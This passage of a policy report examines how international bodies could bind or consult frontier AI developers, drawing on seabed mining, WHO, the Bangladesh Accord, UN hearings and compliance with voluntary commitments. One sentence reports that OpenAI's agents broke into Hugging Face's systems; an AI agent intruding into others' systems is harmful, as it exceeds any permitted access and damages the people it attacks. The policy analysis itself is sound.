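The Authority can fine a contractor in proportion to the seriousness of a violation. It can suspend or end the contract if serious, persistent and wilful violations continue despite warnings. Except in an emergency, it cannot enforce a penalty until the contractor has had a reasonable opportunity to challenge it in court.

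The contractor can bring that challenge before the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. An applicant can also go to the Chamber if the Authority refuses it a contract. The Chamber cannot replace the Authority's judgement with its own on matters the Convention leaves to the Authority's discretion. But States that have joined the Convention must enforce the Chamber's decisions as they would judgments of their own highest courts. By the end of 2025, no company had brought a case.

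The sponsoring State must pass and enforce suitable laws for its contractor. In its 2011 advisory opinion, the Chamber said that a State that does so is not automatically liable for damage the contractor causes. It also held rich and poor States to the same basic standard, so that companies could not seek out lenient "sponsoring States of convenience". An AI scheme would need a similar rule, or a developer might move its headquarters to a small country that would sponsor any company for a fee.

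States would find it much harder to give an AI body the Authority's bargaining power. They gave the Authority control over minerals that nobody was yet mining, whereas frontier developers already have their chips, data centres and customers. Developers would be signing a contract for permission to do what they now do freely. Even the Authority's control is incomplete, since a Canadian mining company has sought a permit from the United States, which never joined the Convention.

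### Vaccines in exchange for viruses

The World Health Organization (WHO) has a more modest arrangement with vaccine makers. In 2007 Indonesia withheld samples of a dangerous bird flu virus because it had learned that an Australian company was using a sample to develop a vaccine Indonesians might be unable to afford. The dispute led WHO's members to adopt the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011.

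The Framework is not a treaty, but the contracts that companies sign under it are binding. A vaccine maker that wants virus samples from WHO's laboratory network must accept at least two of six options. It can, for example, donate at least 10 percent of its pandemic vaccine production to WHO, reserve at least 10 percent for WHO at affordable prices, or license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. In 2012, GSK became the first large vaccine maker to sign such a contract. Disputes that the company and WHO cannot settle by negotiation go to binding arbitration on terms that both accept.

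There has been no influenza pandemic since 2011, so nobody knows whether the manufacturers will deliver. The contracts cover only physical samples, but a company can now develop a vaccine from a virus's genetic sequence, which it may be able to download from a database without signing anything.

WHO's members are trying to extend the bargain to other pathogens through the Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted in May 2025. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20 percent of its production, including at least 10 percent as a donation. Manufacturers would commit to this in contracts with WHO, and an annex to the agreement would set out the details.

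Negotiators have not finished the annex after nine rounds of talks since July 2025, and they plan further rounds from January to March 2027, aiming to finish by May, according to news.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*. Deutschlandfunk's *Ebola-Epidemie im Kongo* (2026) explains that states cannot ratify the pandemic agreement until the annex is finished.

The main dispute is over what a company must sign before it sees the data. KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) reports that some countries want a database open only to registered users who have contracts with WHO. Poorer countries want a guarantee that they will receive the resulting vaccines, while richer ones want scientists to have the data as quickly and easily as possible. Negotiators have also had to settle more basic points. *WHO Member States proceed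 carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes discussions in September about the role of laboratories and databases and even about the term "pathogens with pandemic potential".

An AI body that offered developers information would have the same difficulty. If it published every incident report, developers could read them without signing a contract. Restricting the reports to developers that had signed would give others a reason to sign, but hospitals and small software companies might miss a warning they needed. The scientists want the incident registry to become public eventually, which is probably right for safety but would weaken the body's bargaining position.

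### Clothing brands and security companies

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a five-year agreement with major clothing brands. No State is a party to the Accord, which more than 200 brands and retailers eventually joined.

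The brands promised to make their suppliers accept independent inspections and repair unsafe factories. They also promised to ensure that the suppliers could afford the repairs, and to stop buying from those that refused. In return, the brands got a shared inspection system and some protection for their reputations. A union with a complaint first took it to a committee with equal numbers of brand and union representatives and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. Either side could then take the case to binding arbitration and ask a court in the brand's home country to enforce the award.

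In 2016, the unions used this clause against two brands, whose names remained secret, that they accused of failing to get factories repaired on time. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague administered both cases, and both brands settled before the arbitrators ruled on the merits. One agreed in January 2018 to pay $2.3 million, most of it for repairs at more than 150 factories. The Permanent Court is an intergovernmental organisation, but the brands appeared before the arbitrators only because they had signed a private agreement, and they gained no international status from it.

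Binding terms also deterred some companies. Gap and Walmart objected to legal liability under the Accord and helped set up a separate safety programme. American AI developers would have the same concern, because a plaintiff in a US court could cite any binding promise against them.

Private security companies began with a voluntary international code of conduct. In 2007, guards working for the American company Blackwater killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Nisour Square in Baghdad. Three years later, 58 companies signed the code, which covers matters such as the use of force, and by 2013 more than 700 had signed. By its own terms, the code creates no new legal obligations.

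That year, governments, companies and civil society groups founded an association in Geneva to oversee the code, and each of the three has four seats on its board. A member company must obtain certification, report on its work, accept monitoring and cooperate when someone complains. The association can suspend or expel members. Only about 135 companies joined at the start, so most of the companies that had signed the code did not immediately accept supervision. The US State Department has since required membership for some of its contracts, and Switzerland requires security companies that operate abroad from its territory to follow the code.

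| Arrangement | What the company signs | What it gets | Who enforces | Standing it gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed mining | A contract with the Authority, with a State's sponsorship | Exclusive exploration rights | The Authority and the sponsoring State | Access to an international court, under a treaty |
| Pandemic influenza | A supply contract with WHO | Virus samples | WHO, through arbitration | Arbitration against WHO |
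| Bangladesh Accord | An agreement with unions | Shared inspections and a better reputation | Unions, arbitrators and national courts | Arbitration against the unions |
| Private security | A membership agreement | Access to certain customers | The association, by suspension or expulsion | None internationally; Swiss courts can review the association's decisions |

### Rights that companies already hold

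Foreign investors can often sue a State without a contract with it. In an investment treaty, a State makes a general offer to arbitrate with investors from the other country, and a company accepts it by filing a claim. Investors have brought more than 1,300 known cases. Huawei, for example, started one against Sweden in 2022 after Swedish authorities excluded its equipment from 5G networks. A frontier developer that made a qualifying investment abroad might already have the same right.

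Tribunals disagree about whether the treaty protections in such cases belong to the company or to its home State. When American companies challenged a Mexican tax on soft drinks, one tribunal held in 2007 that the protections belonged to the home State and that investors had only the right to bring the claim. Another held in 2008 that the protections belonged to the investors. On either view, States have given companies a direct right under international law without making them the equals of States.

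Whether companies also have duties under international law is a separate question. In *Urbaser v. Argentina* (2016), Spanish investors sued over the loss of a water and sewerage concession in Greater Buenos Aires. Argentina counterclaimed that the investors had violated the human right to water by failing to invest enough. The tribunal agreed to hear the counterclaim because the treaty allowed either side to bring a dispute. It also rejected the idea that companies can never have duties under international law, and pointed out that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives no "State, group or person" a right to destroy the rights of others.

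The tribunal accepted that a prohibition on violating human rights could apply directly to a company, but it found that the duty to provide water belonged to Argentina. The investors' obligation to invest came only from the concession, which was a matter of Argentine law, so the counterclaim failed.

On this reasoning, a developer might have an international duty not to take part in atrocities. But it would have no duty to test a model for biological risks or report an incident unless a contract, statute or treaty required it. Other tribunals need not follow *Urbaser*. In 2017, a tribunal applied Ecuadorian law when it ordered the American oil company Burlington to pay Ecuador more than $41 million on a counterclaim.

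States can create positive duties for companies by writing them into a treaty. The conventions on oil pollution require the owner of a large tanker to carry insurance and to pay for damage from a spill up to a limit, usually without proof of fault. Victims sue in the courts of the country where the damage occurred, and other parties to the convention must recognise the judgment. An AI treaty could impose similar duties on developers, such as insuring against serious cyberattacks by their own AI agents. But if a developer's home State did not join the treaty, it would have no duty to enforce the judgments.

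### The UN treaty on business and human rights

Since 2014, States have been negotiating a binding UN treaty on business and human rights, which Ecuador and South Africa proposed. The German political foundation FES and the food rights organisation FIAN (2026) argue that voluntary frameworks such as the Guiding Principles cannot hold companies accountable because they lack enforceable duties and effective means of investigation and punishment.

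The open-ended intergovernmental working group's *Updated draft legally binding instrument* (2023) would bind States directly, and companies only through them. Its preamble places the "primary obligation" to protect human rights on the State. The wording the chair suggested in October 2025, reproduced in Backer's *Linda Wood Reporting From the Eleventh session* (2025), also gives States the duty to act on prevention, due diligence and legal liability. Such a treaty might make it easier for a victim to sue OpenAI in a national court, but OpenAI would have no obligations to the UN. Backer, an American law professor, is sceptical of the whole approach, partly because it relies on States, which are much harder to compel than companies.

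The twelfth round of talks, in October 2026, produced only a new timetable, with the next draft due in February 2027. According to taz's *Menschenrechte in der Wirtschaft*, States still disagree about whether victims may sue in the country where a company has its headquarters, whether the treaty should expressly cover environmental damage, and which companies it should cover. China, South Africa and the Gulf States want it to apply only to transnational companies, while the European Union and Brazil want it to apply to all companies. The United States has left the talks, and the European Union attends without formally negotiating.

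CIDSE (2026), a network of Catholic development organisations that supports the treaty, wants negotiators to put substance before speed. Türk called again for a binding instrument in November, but a treaty that has already taken twelve years is unlikely to govern the next few generations of AI models.

Proposals for a treaty on AI itself also tend to put the duties on States. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt dangerous advances in AI capabilities by limiting the size of training runs. The coalition would track AI chips to verify the limits, and each government would have to impose the limits on its own developers.

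### What an international body could offer developers

A contract could come into force much sooner than a treaty, because only one developer and one international body would have to sign it. But the developer would want something in return, and the UN has no chips or customers of its own to offer.

Access to markets is the most valuable thing developers can be offered, and only governments can provide it. Suppose 40 governments agreed to buy AI services only from developers that had signed a contract with the body. The contract might require a developer to keep untested models off outside networks, report serious incidents within 72 hours and admit inspectors. A developer that broke the contract would lose its certificate and could no longer sell to those governments. The US State Department has used its buying power over security companies in much the same way.

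Certification could also save developers time. A company that sells a model in many countries may have to pass different tests for several regulators. If the regulators accepted the body's certificate as proof that a model had passed the tests they have in common, the developer could do those tests once. Small countries would also benefit, because few of them can test a frontier model themselves. The certificate would be of little use to developers selling in countries that require no tests.

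Information is probably the weakest inducement. Governments know things that developers do not, such as which foreign intelligence services are trying to steal models, but they may prefer to tell a company directly. Developers also share information among themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, says it has set up a system for sharing information about threats from frontier AI.

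Such a contract would need carefully drafted remedies. Arbitrators normally award damages for a party's loss, but an international body loses nothing measurable when a developer reports an incident two weeks late. The contract would therefore have to set a payment in advance or let arbitrators order the developer to produce the report. People harmed by a model would have no claim under the contract unless it expressly gave them one.

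The United States and China, the main home States of AI developers, have both joined the New York Convention of 1958, so their courts can enforce foreign arbitral awards. However, both apply the Convention only to disputes arising from commercial relationships, so the drafters should state that the contract is commercial, as a 2019 set of arbitration rules for business and human rights disputes does.

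These inducements might be enough to secure incident reports, inspections and better containment, which would burden a developer far less than losing 40 government customers. They would probably not persuade it to abandon a model that it expected to put it far ahead of its competitors. The developer could refuse to renew its contract, or pay the agreed sum and carry on, and only a State could legally force it to stop.

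### The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Developers may soon have their own membership body. In September 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. According to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*, OpenAI had already confirmed that the three companies were working on the idea, which grew out of a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

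The new authority would support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting incidents and set qualifications for independent auditors. It would also define how developers' voluntary commitments should work in practice, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. The working group has not settled whether the authority should test models itself. Some members want it to because they think the US government's testing centre lacks the resources.

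The companies modelled their planned body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA can fine firms and expel them. These powers are effective because federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to join FINRA, and because a federal agency supervises it. The AI companies had also wanted federal oversight, and in July the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the government could soon agree on such a regulator. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, so the companies now plan to go ahead without the government. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that they have not set out what enforcement powers the body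 would have.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. His concern is reasonable because three companies that wrote the tests could favour their own methods and make compliance expensive for smaller rivals. The security companies' association deals with this risk by giving governments and civil society groups two thirds of its board seats. The AI authority could do the same without federal approval, for example by inviting foreign safety institutes and independent researchers onto its board.

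A membership agreement could bind developers under national law and give an international body the right to receive incident reports, without giving the developers any status in international law. But unless a government or large customer required membership, a developer facing expulsion could simply leave.

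## Giving developers a recognised seat, or keeping them out

States could also admit developers to the bodies in which governments negotiate standards. Supporters and opponents agree that a few companies know far more than any government about how frontier models behave. Supporters conclude that rules written without the companies will fail, while opponents expect the companies to use this knowledge to get rules that suit them.

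### The case for a seat and the case against

*The AI Power Paradox* (2023), by Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, makes the best-known case for giving developers a seat. Bremmer heads a political risk consultancy, and Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, was then running another developer, Inflection AI. They argue that governments neither understand nor control AI, whereas companies decide how to train a model, when to release it and what its users may do. They propose that companies attend international summits and sign agreements on AI, as some have since done in Paris, but without the rights of States.

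Researchers at New York University have made a similar argument. The Center on International Cooperation's *Engaged, But Not Married Yet* notes that industry produced nearly 90 percent of the world's most notable AI models in 2024, and warns that "authority defines rules, but capability determines outcomes". Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, conclude that technology companies need a seat at the table. But they caution that unless the companies are openly accountable to the whole UN membership, smaller States may have to negotiate with powerful firms as well as other governments.

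Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, argued the opposing view at the Security Council on 23 September 2026, shortly before three company executives spoke. He rejected the companies' claim that competition traps them in a race, saying in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, "They’ve told us they would slow down if they could. They can." He asked for scientific independence from the companies, licences for frontier AI and compulsory liability insurance. Developers would still provide evidence, but as licence applicants who had to show independent experts that a system was safe to train and to deploy.

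Lawyers from poorer countries have a longer-standing worry that as corporations gain a larger role at the UN, developing countries will find it harder to use the organisation to constrain them. Daugirdas quotes the Indian scholar B.S. Chimni, who gave this warning in 2004. Giving AI developers a seat could also reward them for becoming powerful before anyone regulated them.

A government can accept Bremmer and Suleyman's premise without accepting their conclusion. Boeing knows more about its aircraft than any regulator does and must share that knowledge to get them certified, but it has no vote on the safety rules. Even so, the US regulator left much of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people in total. A company can therefore have too much influence without a formal seat, because the officials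 who judge its product depend on it for information.

### From invited guest to voting delegate

International bodies admit private actors on very different terms.

| Form of participation | What it allows | What it does not allow | Does it imply legal personality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefer under the Security Council's rule 39 | Speaking at one meeting | Voting, or returning without a new invitation | No |
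| Consultation | Sending comments, and sometimes speaking | Any say in what happens to the comments | No |
| Observer at the General Assembly | Attending and speaking regularly | Voting | No |
| Sector Member of the International Telecommunication Union | Proposing and drafting technical standards, chairing groups | Voting at the conferences of member States | Arguably, to a small extent |
| Employer delegate at the International Labour Organization | Voting on treaties | A seat for any single company | Not for a company |

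Under rule 39 of its rules of procedure, the Security Council may invite anyone it considers competent to give it information. An invitation is a procedural decision, so it needs nine of the fifteen votes and no permanent member can veto it. The Council uses this rule to invite both company executives and much higher-ranking officials. António Costa, the President of the European Council, spoke under rule 39 in a 2025 debate on AI, according to United Nations records.

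Consultation is open to many more companies but guarantees them less, since the consulting body may ignore their comments. Companies often take part through industry associations, as when Gabriel Delsol of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) spoke in an online consultation on the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 18 March 2026.

An observer can attend meetings regularly. In December 2016 the General Assembly granted observer status to the International Chamber of Commerce, the first organisation representing business to receive it. The Assembly made an exception, since it normally reserves the status for States and intergovernmental organisations. The Chamber can speak but not vote. A frontier developer could join the Chamber, but it would have to compete with banks and shipping lines for the Chamber's attention.

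The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, admits companies directly. With its government's approval, a company can become a Sector Member for a standard minimum fee of about 32,000 Swiss francs a year. Its engineers can propose standards, help to write them and chair technical groups. Companies and governments comment together on most technical standards, but only governments can block one at the final stage. The ITU formally consults only governments on standards with regulatory implications. The ITU's founding treaty grants companies their rights to participate, so a Sector Member arguably has a little international legal personality, as a seabed mining company does. Unlike the mining company, it gains no access to an international court.

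One of the ITU's groups already works on benchmarks for AI systems, so a developer wanting to influence how the world tests AI could start there. The developer's government might benefit too. In 2018 China passed laws encouraging private companies to take part in international standard-setting, and by 2021 it held more than 30 percent of the leadership positions in the ITU's technical committees, according to Daugirdas.

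The International Labour Organization (ILO) goes furthest in giving private actors a recognised seat. Each member State sends four delegates to its annual conference: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. Each delegate votes independently, including on new labour treaties, which need a two-thirds majority. The government nominates the employer delegate in agreement with the country's most representative employers' organisations, so the delegate speaks for employers in general. Those organisations also have a limited form of standing, because they can file a complaint with the ILO if a State breaks a labour treaty it has ratified. An individual company can neither vote nor file a complaint.

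Employers have used their position to block some of the ILO's work. In 2012 they objected to how ILO experts had interpreted the right to strike and refused to agree on which countries the conference's compliance committee should examine, so the committee examined none that year.

The ILO's system would be hard to copy for frontier AI. Every country has employers, but a delegation from Peru or Ghana would have no frontier developer to include. The American delegation would have the opposite problem, because one delegate would have to speak for OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI, which disagree about regulation. A body with seats only for the countries that have developers would give the United States and China even more weight than they have now.

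### Rules that keep industry at a distance

Several international bodies restrict companies' participation, to different degrees. Under the UN Charter, the Economic and Social Council can grant consultative status to non-governmental organisations, which lets them attend its public meetings, submit statements and sometimes speak. For-profit companies such as Anthropic cannot hold this status, but a non-profit association representing them can. The International Chamber of Commerce has had it since 1946, and the Frontier Model Forum, which the largest American developers fund, could in principle apply.

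WHO has a more thorough system for dealing with non-State actors. By 2012 the Gates Foundation had become WHO's second-largest contributor, ahead of every member State except the United States, and nearly all of its money was for projects it had chosen. According to Daugirdas, developing countries were worried about the influence of the foundation and of industry, and led the effort to adopt rules on engagement with them. This led to the Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors (2016), which covers companies, foundations, universities and non-governmental organisations.

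Under the framework, WHO staff check an organisation's identity and funding before working with it, and they refuse to deal with the tobacco and arms industries. WHO generally cannot take money from a company for a project in which that company has a direct commercial interest. It can hold hearings in which companies present evidence and answer questions but do not join a debate, and it should publish what they say wherever possible. International business associations can apply to attend meetings of WHO's governing bodies, but individual companies cannot.

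The tobacco treaty is the strictest of these regimes. Article 5.3 of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (2003) requires States to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. Guidelines from 2008 are based on the premise of a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry and public health. They advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when regulation strictly requires it, to do so openly, and to keep the industry's employees out of national delegations. Many governments still report that industry interference is a serious obstacle to carrying out the treaty.

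A similar ban would be a mistake for frontier AI. Health officials can learn how dangerous cigarettes are from hospital records, but an AI regulator cannot learn much about an unreleased model without its developer's help. The safest tobacco policy is also for people to stop smoking, whereas most governments want AI to succeed. WHO's hearings are a much better model than the tobacco guidelines, though two of the tobacco rules would be easy to adopt: publishing records of meetings and keeping developers' employees out of national delegations.

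### Executives before the Security Council

The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, under a British presidency. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the Council that the world could not trust a handful of big technology companies to guarantee the safety of systems they did not yet understand. He said the most useful step was to develop ways of testing AI for its capabilities, possible misuses and safety flaws, as Lederer reported in *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can’t be trusted*.

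Companies did not gain a regular place among the Council's briefers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, briefed the Council when the United States convened a second meeting in December 2024. But Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) listed only the Secretary-General and two academics as expected briefers for the debate South Korea held in September 2025. The country holding that month's presidency largely decides whom to propose, and a company left out has no right to object.

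France held the presidency of the UN Security Council in September 2026 and invited three executives and Bengio to a meeting on AI. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it was the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke in the chamber, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face appeared by video.

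Altman asked for common international standards for measuring what frontier models can do and for assessing their risks. He also wanted a fast system for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts to warn one another about new threats. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he also said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they could monitor it and keep it safe.

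Amodei first proposed agreements narrow enough for every country to support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He then proposed common testing standards and a verification system, so that States could assess frontier models for themselves. He also wanted an international mechanism for reporting serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). He promised that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each new system safe, but said the problem was bigger than any one company, as Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reported.

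Delangue spoke mainly about defence. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, his company used a Chinese model to help repel them because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools, according to The Indian Express. The example supports the argument that defenders should have access to capable models without heavy restrictions. Hugging Face has an interest in that argument, since its business depends on models that people can download and adapt.

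Altman and Amodei would also gain from some of their own proposals, since a global standard based on tests their companies already run would require little extra work from them. But this does not make the proposals bad. Bengio, who wants more distance from the companies, also asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism. The Council could accept the request and have people who do not work for a developer write the definition.

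In their replies, some governments limited the role they would give companies. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said that governments should work with industry but could not "outsource to private companies" their first duty to protect people (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Lepkin, wanted each State to decide on its own controls and the international dialogue to be intergovernmental (Shang and Tan, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, 2026). Under the Russian approach, companies might still give briefings, but they could not be parties to the talks.

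### Developers' plans for an international body

In June 2026, three months before the briefing, OpenAI called for an international organisation for AI. Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the organisation should enable the world to take coordinated action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety work could keep pace. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported that Anthropic had said a week earlier that slowing AI development would probably be a good thing if it were possible. Anthropic was worried that AI models might soon train their own successors.

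Amodei also made a national proposal the same month. He wanted compulsory third-party testing and said that governments should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model that presented unacceptable risks, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. This would give governments the final decision, and developers less control than they would have under the industry's proposed Standards Authority, which its founding companies would design themselves.

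OpenAI had suggested a similar idea in May 2023, when its leaders wrote that superintelligence would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that States are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. In OpenAI's version, an international authority would inspect the most capable AI systems, require audits and restrict deployment, but countries would decide questions such as what an AI should be allowed to say.

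Sceptics can point out that calling for a global body carries little risk for a developer when the main home State opposes one. Both companies were also expected to sell shares to the public in 2026, and a reputation for responsibility may reassure investors. But the proposals count against the idea that developers want a seat only to weaken the rules, because a body that could slow frontier development would threaten the companies' main source of future revenue.

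The proposals leave the most difficult decisions to whoever writes the body's founding text. Someone would have to decide when to slow development and for how long. If developers voted on this, the leading company would have a reason to vote against a pause, and its competitors a reason to vote for one. Developers could also use the votes to coordinate their release dates, which competition law might otherwise prohibit. States would have conflicts of interest too, but they would at least answer to people other than shareholders.

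### Companies at the Geneva dialogue

The UN held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that no earlier international forum on AI had brought together all UN members with companies, civil society groups, academics and technical experts. Companies could speak, but nobody could vote, because the General Assembly had designed the Dialogue for discussion without negotiations.

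In the March consultation, CCIA asked for open calls for written submissions and for both in-person and remote participation. But it opposed "negotiated outcomes, consensus text, or prescriptive recommendations" and preferred chairs' summaries and lists of good practices, according to *CCIA Remarks on the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Delsol, 2026). This is a common position for an industry association, but it differs from OpenAI's wish for an organisation that can slow development, so governments should expect differing views from the private sector.

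More than 1,500 written submissions arrived during six months of preparation, and the largest share came from civil society. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first. A meeting of governments alone might therefore have paid less attention to safety. This is a good reason to admit outsiders, but not necessarily to give companies a special place among them.

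Civil society critics thought the Dialogue asked too little of companies. Urvashi Aneja and Aarushi Gupta (2026), of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, argue in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the discussions and the UN panel's report seldom made clear who was responsible for the harms they described or what role frontier developers played. They also point out that putting officials, executives and campaigners in one room does not make them equally powerful. They want the Dialogue to set clearer expectations of developers, including compulsory disclosures, and to create a formal way for evidence from affected communities to inform its conclusions.

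Outside the Dialogue, executives had better access to leaders. In June, France invited the heads of several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to a working lunch with G7 leaders. In July, the ITU's new AI for Good Global Commission met for the first time. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state and government, the heads of UN agencies, and executives such as Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Anthropic's Jack Clark. The commission focuses on the 2.2 billion people without internet access and has no regulatory power, but its executives meet presidents as fellow members. Most of the campaigners who sent submissions to Geneva never meet presidents at all.

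Company employees had also helped to plan the Dialogue. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, set up a 39-member advisory body on AI that included technology executives. James Manyika of Google co-chaired it, and Bremmer was a member. In 2024 the body recommended a scientific panel and a policy dialogue, which the General Assembly created in 2025. Governments negotiated the final terms, so this does not prove that companies captured the process. But companies can have more influence while an institution is being designed than when they later speak in it, so engagement rules should cover the design stage.

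### Hearing developers without letting them decide

Boston 25 News' *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* reports that Guterres considers it "absolutely essential to have everybody on board", including companies, at any future AI summit. An ninh Thủ đô's *Tổng Thư ký Liên hợp quốc* reports that he has also told the Security Council that companies must be accountable for what they build, as manufacturers are in aviation and medicine. Including companies is compatible with holding them accountable if a governance body can learn from developers without letting them make its decisions.

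WHO's cancer agency, the International Agency for Research on Cancer, has long tried to draw on experts with conflicts of interest without letting them decide the outcome. When it assesses whether a substance causes cancer, it can invite a specialist who has a conflict of interest but also has essential knowledge. The specialist can answer questions but cannot help write the assessment of the cancer evidence or take part in the final classification. Companies can also send observers. Monsanto, which sold the weedkiller glyphosate, had an observer at the 2015 meeting that classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. The company could not stop the decision, and it later campaigned against the agency.

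An AI body could use the same procedure to decide, for example, how soon developers must report a loss of control. OpenAI's engineers would explain what their logs record and how long it takes to confirm an incident. Independent experts would question them, and engineers from other developers would give their own estimates. Cohere, which has accused the leading laboratories of forming a cartel, would have a strong reason to point out any requirement that only those laboratories could afford to meet. The developers would then leave, and the States would choose between a 24-hour and a 72-hour deadline. The body would publish the evidence, except for details that could help an attacker.

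This would keep developers out of the decision, but the decision-makers would still depend on them. The cancer agency relies mainly on research that anyone can read, but much of the evidence about a frontier model is on its developer's servers, so a company without a vote could still choose which results the voters saw. Independent evaluators would need enough access to run their own tests. Engagement rules cannot create that access, so it would have to come from a national law, a contract or the developer's consent.

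Developers could also get around the rules by offering money or staff. Camelli and de Mooij note that the UN gave the Global Dialogue no new regular budget, so it depends on voluntary contributions and existing organisations. A developer could offer to pay for research on testing standards, or lend engineers to a secretariat that cannot afford its own. The UN should refuse such help for any work on rules that would apply to the donor. The work would be slower and governments would have to pay for it, but the UN would avoid the dependence on a private donor that led WHO to write its framework.

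Some companies might refuse to attend on these terms, but most would probably accept them. Clark, Altman and Amodei spoke to the Security Council without a vote, and CCIA asked only to be heard. Governments can also change the terms later. Daugirdas gives the example of the International Accounting Standards Board, a private body whose standards more than a hundred countries had adopted by 2010. After critics complained that it was accountable to nobody outside the profession, governments put it under a monitoring board they controlled.

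Engagement rules can let developers contribute expertise without giving them a role in formal decisions, provided that somebody else can check what they say. A permanent voting seat would add little knowledge that a hearing could not provide, and would be much harder to withdraw. The second Global Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027, could hold the first such hearing on incident reporting, since questioning developers in public requires no negotiated text.

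## Do developers keep commitments that are not binding?

A hearing on incident reporting would achieve little if developers ignored the resulting text. Supporters of non-binding texts expect developers to comply fairly well, because a company that breaks a public promise can lose staff, customers and the trust of regulators. Supporters of contracts, treaties and national laws expect developers to comply only while doing so requires little sacrifice. They predict that developers will publish documents when asked but drop any promise that would delay a valuable model.

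Both sides expect companies to keep easy promises, so evidence that they publish documents can't settle the disagreement. The promises that matter most are those that are expensive, time-consuming or embarrassing for a developer to keep.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. These included testing their models for dangerous capabilities, sharing information about risks and protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

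Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each of the 480 cases separately and agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, and Apple, which had joined only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13 percent.

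Companies did best on commitments that already suited their interests. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also advertises the models. But 11 published no evidence that they met any of the indicators on protecting model weights, and the average score for that commitment was 17 percent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

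A company may guard its model weights well but say nothing about it for security reasons, so a score of zero doesn't prove that it broke its promise. Good scores don't prove that the promises changed anything either. For example, Wang and colleagues gave most companies full marks for watermarking audio and images, often because those companies had no models that generate them. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent and the other ten companies 41 percent, but the six might have done more safety work even if the White House had never asked.

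### The frameworks promised in Seoul

The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because each company promised a safety framework by the Paris AI summit in February 2025. After the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, graded the 16 original signatories. Ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge, and six of them got an F. No company got higher than a B-. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites The Midas Project's tracker and lists six companies as fully compliant, four as partly compliant and six as falling short.

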